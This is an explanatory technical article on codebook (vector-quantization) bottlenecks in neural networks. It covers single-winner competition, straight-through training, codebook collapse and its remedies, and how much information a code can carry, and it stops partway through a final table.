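# Codebook bottlenecks: forcing a neural network to represent each activation with one or a few learned codes

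## What is a codebook bottleneck, and why is it competition with a single winner?

A codebook bottleneck is a neural network layer that replaces each activation vector from the previous layer with the closest match from a learned set of vectors. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one position in the input. Each vector in the learned set is a code, and the full set of C codes is the codebook. Some versions output the sum of a few codes. The number of codes that may be active at once is k, so when k is 1, the output is a single code.

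Codebook bottlenecks use vector quantization, which engineers developed decades ago to compress speech and images. It reached modern deep learning in 2017 with the VQ-VAE, a network that compresses its input into codes and rebuilds the input from them. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put codebooks inside language models because they wanted people to be able to read the models' inner state.

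### What makes a layer hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation vector, a list of numbers, for every token. Each position in that vector is called a neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model whose main processing layer has 512 neurons, so that layer produces 512 numbers for each token.

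A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a month of the year". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active gives little information about which of the four is present. Reading a layer would be easy if every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one feature.

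Superposition is one proposed cause. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three features, so it is ambiguous on its own, but the two values together identify the feature if only one is present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

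### Competition between units

Competition limits how many units in a layer can respond at once. Each unit computes a score for the incoming vector. Under winner-take-all, only the unit with the highest score stays on and the others output zero, while top-k competition keeps the k units with the highest scores. Early neural models got this effect by wiring the units to inhibit one another, so that the strongest shut down the rest. Current software computes all the scores and keeps the largest.

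Vector quantization represents a vector by the nearest member of a finite set of vectors. *Vector Quantization in Speech Coding*, a tutorial review, contrasts this with scalar quantization, which rounds each value independently. For a layer of 512 neurons, scalar quantization would leave 512 rounded values to interpret, while vector quantization leaves a single choice of code that determines all 512 outputs.

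Tamkin and colleagues built a layer that scores every code against the activation vector a and outputs the unweighted sum of the k best-scoring codes, for any choice of k. With k = 1, the layer outputs only the best-scoring code, so it is a vector quantizer.

### The nearest code is the winning unit

The definition of vector quantization mentions distances and the definition of winner-take-all mentions scores, but a line of algebra shows that the two describe the same contest. The squared Euclidean distance between an activation vector a and a code c expands to

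‖a − c‖² = ‖a‖² − 2 a·c + ‖c‖²

where a·c is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and ‖c‖ is the length of c. The term ‖a‖² is the same for every code, so it cannot affect which code is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the search for the smallest value into a search for the largest:

nearest code = the code with the largest a·c − ½‖c‖²

A linear unit computes this score if its weights are the entries of c and its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) is −½‖c‖². A codebook of C codes is therefore a layer of C linear units followed by winner-take-all.

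Take a = (0.9, 0.5) and a codebook of three codes:

| Code c | Squared distance to a | a·c | ½‖c‖² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The third code has the smallest distance and the highest score, so the layer outputs (0.7, 0.7).

*Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) describes the same correspondence for full layers. Computing squared distances to a set of stored vectors has the structure of an ordinary fully connected layer, a linear transformation plus a bias, except that the stored vectors and the input determine the bias instead of it being learned freely. The input contributes the same amount to every code's distance, so its contribution cancels when choosing the winner, leaving a bias that depends only on the length of the code.

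That bias keeps a code from winning just because it is long. If we replace the third code with (1.4, 1.4), which points the same way but is twice as long, its dot product with a rises to 1.96, more than double that of any other code, but its squared distance is now 1.06 and its score is 0. The nearest-code rule therefore picks (1, 0), even though the longer code has the largest dot product. *Norm-Explicit Quantization* (2019), a paper on fast search through large sets of vectors, similarly notes that a vector's dot product with itself may not be the largest in the set, although its distance to itself is always the smallest.

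Tamkin and colleagues use a third rule, cosine similarity, which divides a·c by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. This is also a competition between linear units, with weights c/‖c‖ and no bias, and (1.4, 1.4) would still win. The three rules agree whenever all the codes have the same length. *Deep Spherical Quantization for Image Search* (2019) uses the simplest case, in which every vector has length 1 and the squared distance is 2 − 2 a·c.

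### One winner, and no strength

A codebook with k = 1 allows only one active unit in a layer and discards how strongly that unit responded. These two restrictions are easy to confuse.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the difference visible. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

a ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

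where b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is a strength, zero or greater, that the SAE computes from a. Suppose that only the largest fᵢ survives and the SAE sets the others to zero. This top-1 SAE has a single winner, but the winner still comes with a number attached.

In a small example, b is zero, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each strength is the dot product of a direction with a. For a = (0.9, 0.5), the third direction wins with strength 0.99, and the output is (0.7, 0.7), just as with the codebook. If the input doubles to (1.8, 1.0), the same direction wins with twice the strength, and the top-1 SAE outputs (1.4, 1.4). The original codebook still outputs (0.7, 0.7), which remains the nearest code at a squared distance of 1.30, against 1.64 and 3.24 for the other two. If the doubling carried information for later layers, such as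 how certain the network was or how intense a sentiment was, the codebook loses it.

Either restriction can occur without the other:

| | Strength kept | Strength discarded |
|---|---|---|
| One unit active | top-1 SAE | codebook with k = 1 |
| Several units active | ordinary SAE | codebook with k above 1 |

Some designs fall between the columns. *Norm-Explicit Quantization* uses separate codebooks for a vector's length and direction, which preserves a coarse version of the strength. It does this because errors in length distorted dot products more than errors in angle did. A designer can therefore use a single winner without discarding the strength entirely. This also means that when a codebook model is easier to interpret than an ordinary one, or worse at its task, the reason may be the loss of strength rather than the single winner.

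### Where the method came from

Researchers developed single-winner learning while looking for ways a neural network could find structure in its inputs without being given the correct outputs. In 1985, David Rumelhart and David Zipser described a simple version called competitive learning, which built on models from the 1970s. In each group of units, the one with the largest input outputs 1 and the others output 0. Only the winner learns, by shifting a fixed fraction of its weight onto the input lines that were active.

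In one experiment, the inputs formed a 4 × 4 grid, and each pattern switched on two neighbouring points, which gives 24 possible patterns. Two units competed to respond to each pattern. After training, one unit usually won for pairs in one half of the grid and the other unit won for the rest, most often with a vertical or horizontal border between the halves. The learning rule contained no information about the grid, so the units picked up the layout from which points were active together.

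Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map, from the same period, arranges the units on a grid. The winner's neighbours on the grid learn along with it, so nearby units come to respond to similar inputs.

In vector form, the winner-only rule moves the winning code a small fraction η of the way towards the input:

c ← c + η(a − c)

With η = 0.1, the winner in the worked example moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.72, 0.68), and the two losing codes don't move. This is a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖a − c‖², so competitive learning gradually fits a codebook, one input at a time.

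Signal-processing engineers fitted codebooks to a whole dataset at once. The standard procedure, which statisticians know as k-means, alternates two steps that Aalto University's *Vector quantization* lays out: assign every vector to its best code, then move each code to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can make the total squared error worse, since the first picks the nearest code for each vector and the mean is the point with the least total squared distance to its group. The procedure therefore settles, but possibly in a local minimum, where a different starting codebook would have ended up better. (The k in the name k-means is the number of codes, which here is C.)

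The Linde-Buzo-Gray algorithm (Linde, Buzo and Gray, 1980, *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design*) adds a way to grow the codebook. It splits every code into two slightly different copies, then runs the alternating steps again on the doubled codebook. The larger codebook starts out at least as good as the smaller one because it still contains all the old codes.

### The cells of a codebook

Linde, Buzo and Gray describe a quantizer as a codebook together with a partition of the input space into sets, one for each code. When each vector is assigned to its nearest code, the codebook determines the partition, and each set, called a cell, contains the vectors closer to its code than to any other. The layer replaces every vector in a cell with the same code, so the rest of the network can't use this layer's output to tell them apart.

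Each code's score is linear in a, so the points where two codes have equal scores form a flat boundary, with one code winning on each side. A code's cell is the region where it wins every such comparison. The cell is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the cell stays inside it. *Quantization and Codebook Stability of Euclidean and KL Lattice Quantizers* (2026) uses this argument for a quantizer of probability distributions, but the argument doesn't depend on that setting.

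In the worked example, the boundary between (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) is the line 0.3a₁ − 0.7a₂ = 0.01, where a₁ and a₂ are the two entries of a. If a₁ is held at 0.9, the output stays at (0.7, 0.7) as a₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Between 0.38 and 0.36, the vector crosses the line and the output jumps to (1, 0). A tiny change across a border therefore changes the output, even though a large change within a cell does not.

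With cosine similarity, all the boundaries pass through the origin, so the cells are cones and lengthening an activation vector never moves it into another cell. Under either rule, the cells fill the whole space, so even an activation vector unlike anything in the training data receives a code.

With k = 1, each code covers a single connected region of activation space, because the region is convex. This doesn't guarantee that the inputs landing in the region have anything in common that a human would recognize. That depends on how the network has arranged its activation vectors.

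### Why one winner might mean one meaning

The hope was to avoid superposition. In the example with two neurons and three features, a reader has to decode a pattern spread over both neurons. If only one unit can be active at a time, there is no pattern across units to decode. A codebook can also hold far more codes than the layer has neurons, so features don't have to share a code for lack of room. Bricken and colleagues at first thought that sparse activations might make a model fully monosemantic but perform much worse. They judged that such a model would have been very valuable for research even if it was too weak for practical use.

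Discarding the strength also prevents a network from encoding extra information in it. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish treating features as directions, the usual assumption behind SAEs, from treating them as points, as a codebook does. A direction with a graded strength x can carry several features at once. In their example, a later layer compares x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so low, medium and high strengths can represent three different features. Graded values are also ambiguous, since a strength of 0.52 might mean that the network is half sure of a feature or that a faint version of the feature is present. And a network can carry information in many weak activations that an interpreter dismisses as noise. A code, by contrast, has a fixed length when active and contributes exactly zero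 when inactive.

Tamkin and colleagues compare a network with codebook bottlenecks to ordinary software, whose state consists of discrete variables with separate jobs. Each code is either active or not, so a person can go through the finite list of codes, collect the passages where each one was active, and guess its role without choosing an activation threshold. For example, a code that is active mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" probably relates to fire.

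Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that a model might still pack several features into one code, and that on-or-off codes are a poor fit for graded properties such as sentiment. Different kinds of input can share a code because the single-winner rule only limits how many codes are active for each input. Bricken and colleagues had already trained models with exactly one active unit and found that individual neurons were still polysemantic, even though superposition was gone.

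## How is a network trained through a choice of one code, and why do codes go unused?

The methods of the 1980s fitted a codebook to fixed vectors. A codebook bottleneck inside a network is harder to train because the layers before it are also learning, so the vectors it has to match keep changing. Choosing a code also blocks the usual way of sending error information back to those layers. The VQ-VAE worked around this with a simple approximation, which Tamkin and colleagues later used in their language models.

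### Encoder, codebook, decoder

A VQ-VAE has an encoder, which turns the input into activation vectors, a codebook, which is used to replace each vector with its nearest code, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the input from the codes alone. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) applied this to photographs of 128 × 128 pixels. The encoder produced a 32 × 32 grid of vectors, each of which was replaced with one of 512 codes. Picking one of 512 codes takes 9 bits, so the whole grid takes 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer than the raw pixels. The rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

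They had also tried starting with a weighted blend of codes and gradually narrowing it to a single choice during training. This failed when they trained from scratch because the decoder always learned to undo the blend and recover the original vector, so no quantization took place. The graded weights of a blend can carry the information that a single on-or-off code discards.

### Getting a gradient past the choice

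Networks learn from gradients. The gradient for a number in the network is the rate at which the loss (the measure of error) rises as that number increases, and each training step moves the number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Choosing a code gives no useful gradient. The output is constant while the activation stays within one code's cell, so the gradient there is zero, and the output jumps at the border between cells, where the gradient doesn't exist.

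The straight-through estimator ignores this. The decoder computes a gradient for its input, the winning code c, and the training procedure copies that gradient to the activation vector a, as if the codebook had been the identity function. In a program this takes one line:

output = a + sg[c − a]

The stop-gradient operator, sg, returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The output therefore equals c, but its gradient with respect to a is the same as if the output were a.

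Copying the gradient around the codebook means that the codes learn nothing from the reconstruction error. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss:

L = reconstruction loss + ‖sg[a] − c‖² + β‖a − sg[c]‖²

The second term, the codebook loss, pulls the winning code towards a, which stays fixed. This is the same winner-only rule as in competitive learning. The third term, the commitment loss, pulls a towards the code, which stays fixed. Both terms measure the same distance, and the stop-gradients determine whether the code or a moves. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing whenever the codes learn more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25 and saw no change in their results for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

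### One training step in numbers

The earlier example had the vector a = (0.9, 0.5) and a codebook with codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Suppose the decoder has weights (1, 2), so it outputs the first entry plus twice the second, and the correct output is 2. The bottleneck selects the third code, and the decoder outputs 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1.

The reconstruction loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The codebook loss is the squared distance from a to the winner, 0.08, and the commitment loss is a quarter of that, 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, the parts move as follows:

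| Part | Gradient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output a | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.87, 0.47) |
| Winning code | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.74, 0.66) |
| Decoder weights | (0.14, 0.14) | (1, 2) | (0.986, 1.986) |
| Losing codes | none | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The encoder receives the sum of the copied gradient, (0.2, 0.4), and the commitment loss's gradient, (0.1, −0.1). The table is simplified in that it shows a being moved directly. A real encoder can change a only by changing its weights, which also shifts its outputs for every other input.

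On the same input, the decoder now outputs 2.04, and the reconstruction loss has dropped from 0.01 to about 0.002. All of that improvement came from the changes to the code and the decoder, because the encoder's new output, (0.87, 0.47), is still in the third code's cell. The encoder can change what the decoder receives only by moving its output across a border into another code's cell, which may take many steps.

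### How wrong the copied gradient can be

In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders*, De Fauw, Dieleman and Simonyan (2019) describe the encoder's gradients under this rule as approximate. In the worked example, the copied gradient for a, (0.2, 0.4), was exactly the opposite of the gradient without the codebook. The decoder would then have received (0.9, 0.5) and output 1.9, which is too low, and the gradient for a would have been (−0.2, −0.4).

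Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, derive an approximate formula for this bias. Let ε = c − a be the quantization error. Leaving out the encoder's own weights, which multiply both sides,

copied gradient − gradient without the codebook ≈ Hε

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the decoder's loss with respect to its input, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as that input moves. In the example, ε is (−0.2, 0.2) and Hε is (0.4, 0.8), which equals the gap between the two gradients. The bias is small when the codes are close to the activation vectors and tends to grow as the distance increases. A codebook that fits the activations poorly therefore also gives the encoder worse gradients.

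### Updating the codes with a moving average

The codebook loss has an alternative, based on the k-means step that moves each code to the mean of its vectors. A network sees only a small batch of data at a time, so an appendix to the VQ-VAE paper replaces the mean with a running one. For each code, the procedure keeps a running count N and a running sum m:

N ← γN + (1 − γ)n

m ← γm + (1 − γ)(sum of the n vectors assigned in this batch)

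c = m / N

The constant γ sets how slowly the influence of old batches fades. Van den Oord and colleagues found that 0.99 worked well, although they didn't use this version in their paper's experiments. De Fauw and colleagues used it in place of the codebook loss.

For example, suppose the code (0.7, 0.7) has N = 2 and m = (1.4, 1.4), and one batch assigns it the single vector (0.9, 0.5). The new values are N = 1.99 and m = (1.395, 1.391), so the code moves to about (0.701, 0.699). The moving average smooths the code's path by keeping this step small. If the batch assigns it nothing, N and m both shrink by 1%, so their ratio doesn't change and the code stays where it was.

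### Why losing codes stay behind

A code that is never chosen is called dead, and a codebook has collapsed when most of its codes are dead. Dead codes waste capacity. They also force inputs that could have had separate codes to share one, which is a problem if each code is meant to have a single meaning. Codebook collapse is different from posterior collapse, a problem the VQ-VAE was designed to avoid, in which a powerful decoder learns to ignore the codes.

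Some codes go unused because they start far from all the activation vectors. Other codes are always closer, so these codes are never chosen and never get an update that would bring them closer. This can also happen when a codebook is fitted to fixed vectors. When the encoder is training too, its outputs can move away from a code that started near them, and that code can also go unused.

In the example, the third code is at (0.74, 0.66) after the first training step. A second input has the activation vector (0.9, 0.2). Its nearest code is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the third code. If several updates driven by other inputs then shift the encoder's output for this input to (0.9, 0.45), its squared distance to (1, 0) rises to 0.21, because that code was assigned no inputs in the meantime and hasn't moved. The squared distance to the third code is now only 0.07,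 so the input is assigned to that code instead. If (1, 0) had moved up with the activation vectors, to (1, 0.25), the squared distance would still be 0.05 and the input would still be assigned to it. Without this input, nothing updates the code (1, 0), while the encoder's outputs continue to shift.

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) describe the same sequence for a general encoder in *Beyond Stationarity*. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues add that the process can reinforce itself. With fewer codes in use, each one has to represent a wider range of encoder outputs, so the quantization error ε grows. A larger ε makes the encoder's gradients more biased, which can make the encoder change more erratically and leave more codes unused.

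### Measuring how much of a codebook is in use

The simplest measure of codebook use is the share of codes chosen at least once on a test set. It tends to overstate use because it counts a code chosen once the same as a code chosen a million times. A model that turns each of 50,000 images into 256 codes makes 12.8 million choices, and a code needs to be chosen in only one of them to count as used.

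Perplexity takes the frequencies into account. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, define it as the exponential of the entropy of code usage:

perplexity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all choices that code i wins. Four codes that each win a quarter of the time have a perplexity of 4, and if one code wins everything the perplexity is 1. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is about 2.6, although all four codes are in use. It can be read as the effective number of codes.

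A low perplexity isn't always a fault, because a codebook that represents language faithfully might well be uneven. In one of Tamkin and colleagues' language models, a few codes were active extremely often and many hardly ever, a pattern they compare to word frequencies.

### What the 2026 experiments found

*Beyond Stationarity*, from February 2026, identifies the moving encoder as the fundamental cause of collapse. Lu and colleagues trained models on 30,000 photographs of faces with codes of 64 numbers each. VQGAN-FC, a descendant of the VQ-VAE, used 66% of a codebook of 64 codes, 3% of 1,024, and close to none of 8,912. By their account, larger batches should also help, because more codes get an update each time the encoder moves. Reconstructions did improve with batch size in a model with 64 codes, but that experiment doesn't report the share of codes in use, and larger batches can help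 training for other reasons.

The June paper, *NSVQ*, has a more direct test, in which Lu and colleagues multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10 and kept the other settings fixed. In a model without protections, raising the learning rate made the encoder drift further and more positions switch codes between checkpoints. Code usage collapsed and the reconstructions degraded badly. Lu and colleagues then repeated the runs while also moving nearby codes that had not been chosen and replacing dead ones. Drift and switching still increased with the learning rate, but usage and image quality stayed nearly constant. Drift therefore seems to be harmful only when the codes can't keep up with the encoder.

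A second experiment controlled for bad starting positions. The researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder to convergence, fitted a codebook to its activation vectors with k-means, then inserted the codebook and continued training. Codebook usage still fell, even though every code had started in a sensible place. This is good evidence that drift can make codes go unused even when they start in good positions. It doesn't show that drift is the only cause, and the June paper calls drift "a key driver" rather than the fundamental one.

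Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-wise Vector Quantization*, argue that codes go unused because patches of different images often look alike. The patches' activation vectors therefore bunch together, and early in training a few codes are chosen for nearly all of them. In their comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary vector quantization used 4.5% of 16,384 codes. They then divided the encoder's output so that each code represented one channel (a single feature map covering the whole image) instead of one patch. With the same number of codes per image and the same code size, usage rose to 100% without any special remedy for unused codes.

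The two explanations are compatible. Similar patches would mostly select the same few codes, and drift would then move the activation vectors away from the other codes. The result of Song and colleagues is evidence against drift being sufficient by itself, because their encoder was also learning throughout. How badly a codebook collapses evidently depends on what it has to represent, so percentages from image models may not apply to language models.

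### Remedies that change who wins or who learns

Researchers encountered dead units, which never win an input, long before the VQ-VAE. In 1985, Rumelhart and Zipser addressed the problem with leaky learning, in which the losing units also move towards each input, but much more slowly than the winner. A dead unit therefore drifts towards the inputs until it starts to win some of them.

The extra loss term in *NSVQ* works similarly. It pulls each losing code j towards a with a weight proportional to exp(−dⱼ/τ), where dⱼ is the code's squared distance from a and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the worked example, with the paper's setting of τ = 0.35, the losing code (1, 0) gets a weight of 0.36 and the more distant (0, 1) gets 0.04. The bottleneck still outputs only the winning code. On ImageNet, with 65,536 codes, this term alone raised code usage from 1.4% to 99.1%.

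In 1988, Duane DeSieno changed the contest itself by giving each unit a "conscience". The network tracks the share p of contests that each unit has won and adjusts its distance accordingly:

adjusted distance = ‖a − c‖² − λ(1/C − p)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. A unit that wins more than its fair share, 1/C, has to be closer to win again. Suppose that the third code in the example has won 80% of the time, (1, 0) 20% and (0, 1) never. With λ = 0.5, their adjusted distances are 0.31, 0.19 and 0.89, so (1, 0) wins the vector and moves towards it. The price is that the input gets a code that isn't the nearest one, with a larger quantization error. The rule also assumes that equal use is desirable, which for language is doubtful.

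### Restarting dead codes

Another approach moves codes after they fall out of use. Reyhanian and Wiskott counted how often each code was chosen over the last 10 batches and reset any code below a threshold to an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5 and found that 2 worked best. They also started every code at the encoder's output for a random training example, so that none began in an empty region. Perplexity rose and reconstruction error fell with each intervention they added.

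*NSVQ* replaces each dead code with a copy of a live one plus a little noise, and it is more likely to copy codes that are used more often. This resembles the splitting step of Linde, Buzo and Gray, in which two nearly identical codes divide a crowded cell between them. A revived code can fall behind again while the encoder is still changing. In a smaller test on faces, replacement alone brought usage to 82%, the distance-weighted pull alone brought it to 84%, and the two together reached 99%. A schedule that froze the encoder late in training, without either protection, reached only 36%; freezing stops the drift but doesn't revive codes that have already died.

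### Moving all the codes together

SimVQ, a method from 2024, multiplies a fixed set of base codes by one learned matrix W to get the codes it uses. Training adjusts W to bring the chosen code closer to the activation a. Because every code depends on W, the codes that weren't chosen move too.

If W starts as the identity matrix, one training step moves a losing code by

2η (bⱼ · b_w)(a − c_w)

where η is the step size, c_w is the winning code, and b_w and bⱼ are the base codes of the winner and the loser. In the worked example, with η = 0.1, the winner goes from (0.7, 0.7) to about (0.739, 0.661). The code (1, 0) goes to (1.028, −0.028), and (0, 1) goes to (0.028, 0.972). All three shift in the same direction, down and to the right. This is useful if the whole cloud of activation vectors is moving that way. But (1, 0) has ended up further from a than before, because its movement follows the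 winner's correction and not its own distance from the data.

Lu and colleagues make a related objection in *Beyond Stationarity*. The clearest case is a codebook of single numbers, where W is also a single number and can only scale all the codes together. It generally can't produce the k-means solution, in which each code sits at the mean of its own cell. Their alternative, TransVQ, replaces the matrix with a small transformer, but the difference in practice was modest. On the face images, with 8,912 codes, both methods used the full codebook, and TransVQ scored 13.70 against SimVQ's 14.37 on rFID, a distance between the statistics of the rebuilt images and the originals (lower is better).

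### Correcting the gradient

The rotation trick changes the gradient the encoder receives and does not act on the losing codes. It treats the step from a to c as a rotation followed by a change of length, and holds both constant when gradients pass back. The gradient therefore undergoes the reverse rotation and the same scaling on its way to the encoder. In the worked example, c lies 16 degrees anticlockwise from a and is 4% shorter, so the decoder's gradient (0.2, 0.4) turns 16 degrees clockwise and shrinks by 4%, and the encoder receives (0.29, 0.32). When two vectors in the same cell have the same decoder gradient, the straight-through estimator gives them the same encoder gradient, while the rotation trick gives each a gradient that depends on where it is in the cell.

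The trick doesn't directly change the codes that aren't chosen, so it can only affect usage by improving the encoder. Song and colleagues list 27% usage for it with a codebook of 16,384 codes and 1,024 codes per image, against 2.8% for ordinary vector quantization and 100% for SimVQ. The comparison is rough because the 27% comes from earlier work, not their own training runs. It suggests that a better gradient helps but doesn't prevent collapse.

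### Removing the contest

Finite scalar quantization has no learned codes. The network compresses each activation vector to a few numbers and rounds each number to one of a few fixed levels. Six numbers with 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 64,000 combinations, each of which acts as a code. The codes form a fixed grid, so a code can't miss training updates by going unchosen. The encoder has to learn to spread its outputs over the grid, and the rounding still needs a straight-through gradient.

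This is scalar quantization applied to a much shorter vector. It avoids the usual collapse because the codes don't compete with each other. Someone interpreting the network then reads the layer's state as a combination of six settings, rather than as one code chosen from a list of separate codes. Neighbouring codes share most of their settings.

### Full usage is not the same as a good codebook

*NSVQ* compares several of these methods on ImageNet at the same resolution, with 256 codes per image:

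| Method | Codes | Share used | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector quantization | 65,536 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving-average update | 65,536 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| Finite scalar quantization | 64,000 | 100% | 2.80 |
| Lookup with 8 numbers per code | 65,536 | 100% | 2.63 |
| SimVQ | 65,536 | 100% | 2.39 |
| Full NSVQ procedure | 65,536 | 100% | 2.10 |

Ordinary vector quantization kept only about 900 codes in use. The fourth row is VQGAN-FC, which looks up codes in an 8-dimensional space. With 128 dimensions, the same method used 1.4% of its codes. Among sizes from 8 to 128, Reyhanian and Wiskott also got their best reconstructions with 8 dimensions per code, but reconstructions were much worse below 8.

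A code can be chosen regularly and still poorly approximate the vectors assigned to it. Four of these methods use every code, yet their scores range from 2.10 to 2.80. In a more extreme case from the face experiments, with 64 codes of 64 numbers each, the moving-average update used every code and scored 159, while VQGAN-FC used two thirds of them and scored 24.

Moving-average updates also gave very different results in the two papers. Networks trained with them used every code in all the face experiments, with codebooks of up to 8,912 codes, but only 4.5% of 65,536 codes on ImageNet. The data, network and codebook size all differed, so the results don't show which of these caused the difference.

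### Dead codes in a model built for interpretation

Tamkin and colleagues counted active codes in a small language model trained on sequences from a finite-state machine whose true states they knew. The model had 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each and chose one code at a time from each. Over about 1.3 million test positions, the number of codes active at least once ranged from 11 to 3,071 per codebook. About 7% of all codes were active.

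The codebook with 11 active codes out of 10,000 is in the first layer, after the block that processes each position separately. Its active codes mostly correspond to the tokens themselves, which are the ten digits. A codebook at that point may have little else to distinguish, which would explain why nearly all of its codes are dead. In the third layer, where the model has to combine digits into states, the codebooks had between 943 and 3,071 active codes.

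Tamkin and colleagues found that training with fewer codes from the start gave worse accuracy than starting with more codes than the model needed. They suggest that dead codes play some role in training, but they don't identify it. A large initial codebook may make it more likely that some code lies near wherever the activation vectors move, so the extra codes could be useful early on even if most are never chosen again. Initializing the codebook with k-means, which should give every code a sensible position, brought no benefit in their experiments.

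## How much information can one code carry?

A codebook can pass on only a limited amount of information, even when none of its codes are dead. With k = 1, the output is one of C vectors, and specifying which one takes log₂ C bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a codebook of 1,024 codes can convey the answers to ten such questions about the input, and each doubling of the codebook adds one more. In *Variable-rate discrete representation learning*, Dieleman, Nash and colleagues (2021) count this explicit limit as an advantage of discrete layers. A designer sets it by choosing the number of channels and the number of values each can take, whereas the limit on a continuous layer usually comes from a training penalty, which enforces it only softly.

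### Counting the possible outputs

With k winners from one codebook, the order of the codes in the sum doesn't matter, so the number of possible outputs is the number of ways to choose k items from C:

capacity = log₂ (C choose k), where C choose k = C! / (k! (C − k)!)

For C = 10,000, a single choice is worth 13.3 bits. Eight choices in a fixed order would be worth 106.3 bits, but every set of eight codes has 8! = 40,320 possible orders, all with the same sum. Dividing by 40,320 takes away 15.3 bits and leaves 91. Tamkin and colleagues give these capacities, rounded up to whole bits:

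| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

Even with 100 winners, the codebook has only a fifth of the capacity of a coarsely rounded vector.

All of these figures are upper limits. A single-winner codebook passes on at most the entropy of its code usage, which is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Four codes with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 carry 1.4 bits, not 2. In Tamkin and colleagues' state-machine model, the codebook with 11 active codes could carry at most 3.5 bits, and the one with 3,071 at most 11.6.

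When several codes are selected at once, some sets of codes may also be impossible. For example, if four codes in two dimensions point up, down, left and right, the two most similar to an activation vector are always neighbours, such as up and right, so only four of the six pairs can be selected. The 4,096 bits of the rounded vector are also an upper limit, because the numbers in a real activation vector are correlated.

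### Independent features need a code for every combination

Suppose a text has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in French, whether it is about sport and whether it is inside a quotation. If each can occur with any of the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a single-winner codebook needs a code for every one of them to preserve all ten answers. An eleventh feature doubles the number, and a codebook of 10,000 codes runs out after thirteen. Ten units that can be active together do the same job with one unit per feature. (A layer that always has exactly ten winners needs 20 codes, because "no" then needs a code as well.)

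A person reading the codebook of 1,024 would find no single code for "in French", because 512 codes each stand for French together with a different combination of the other nine features. Using a single code works well for features that exclude one another, such as the months of the year, which need only twelve codes.

Fewer codes are needed when features are rare. If each of the ten features is independently present in 10% of texts, 93% of texts have at most two of them, and 56 codes are enough to cover those texts. But even if features are rare, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If each text has ten of 1,000 possible features, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. No codebook could have a code for each, so texts with different features would have to share codes.

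### Cooperative vector quantization

This problem was known well before codebooks were used in language models. Hinton and Zemel wrote in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1994) that vector quantization is powerful because the mapping from input to code can be very non-linear, but weak because the code is "purely local", meaning that it identifies only the single winning unit. Principal components analysis describes an input as a weighted sum of fixed directions, so several units share the description, but its mapping is linear.

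Their method, cooperative vector quantization, which they called factorial, aims to combine the two. It divides the units into g pools of m units each. One unit wins in each pool, and the network rebuilds the input from all the winners. There are m^g possible combinations, so the capacity is g log₂ m bits. For example, ten yes-or-no features need ten pools of two units.

Hinton and Zemel tested this on 200 images of 8 × 12 pixels, each showing a smooth curve through five points at random heights. They compared four pools of 6 units with a single pool of 24 by counting the bits needed to describe a new image. Some of these bits name the winning units, and the rest correct the errors left in the reconstruction. Zemel and Hinton counted bits the same way in a companion paper.

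| Network | Code cost | Reconstruction cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pools of 6 units | 7 bits | 18 bits | 25 bits |
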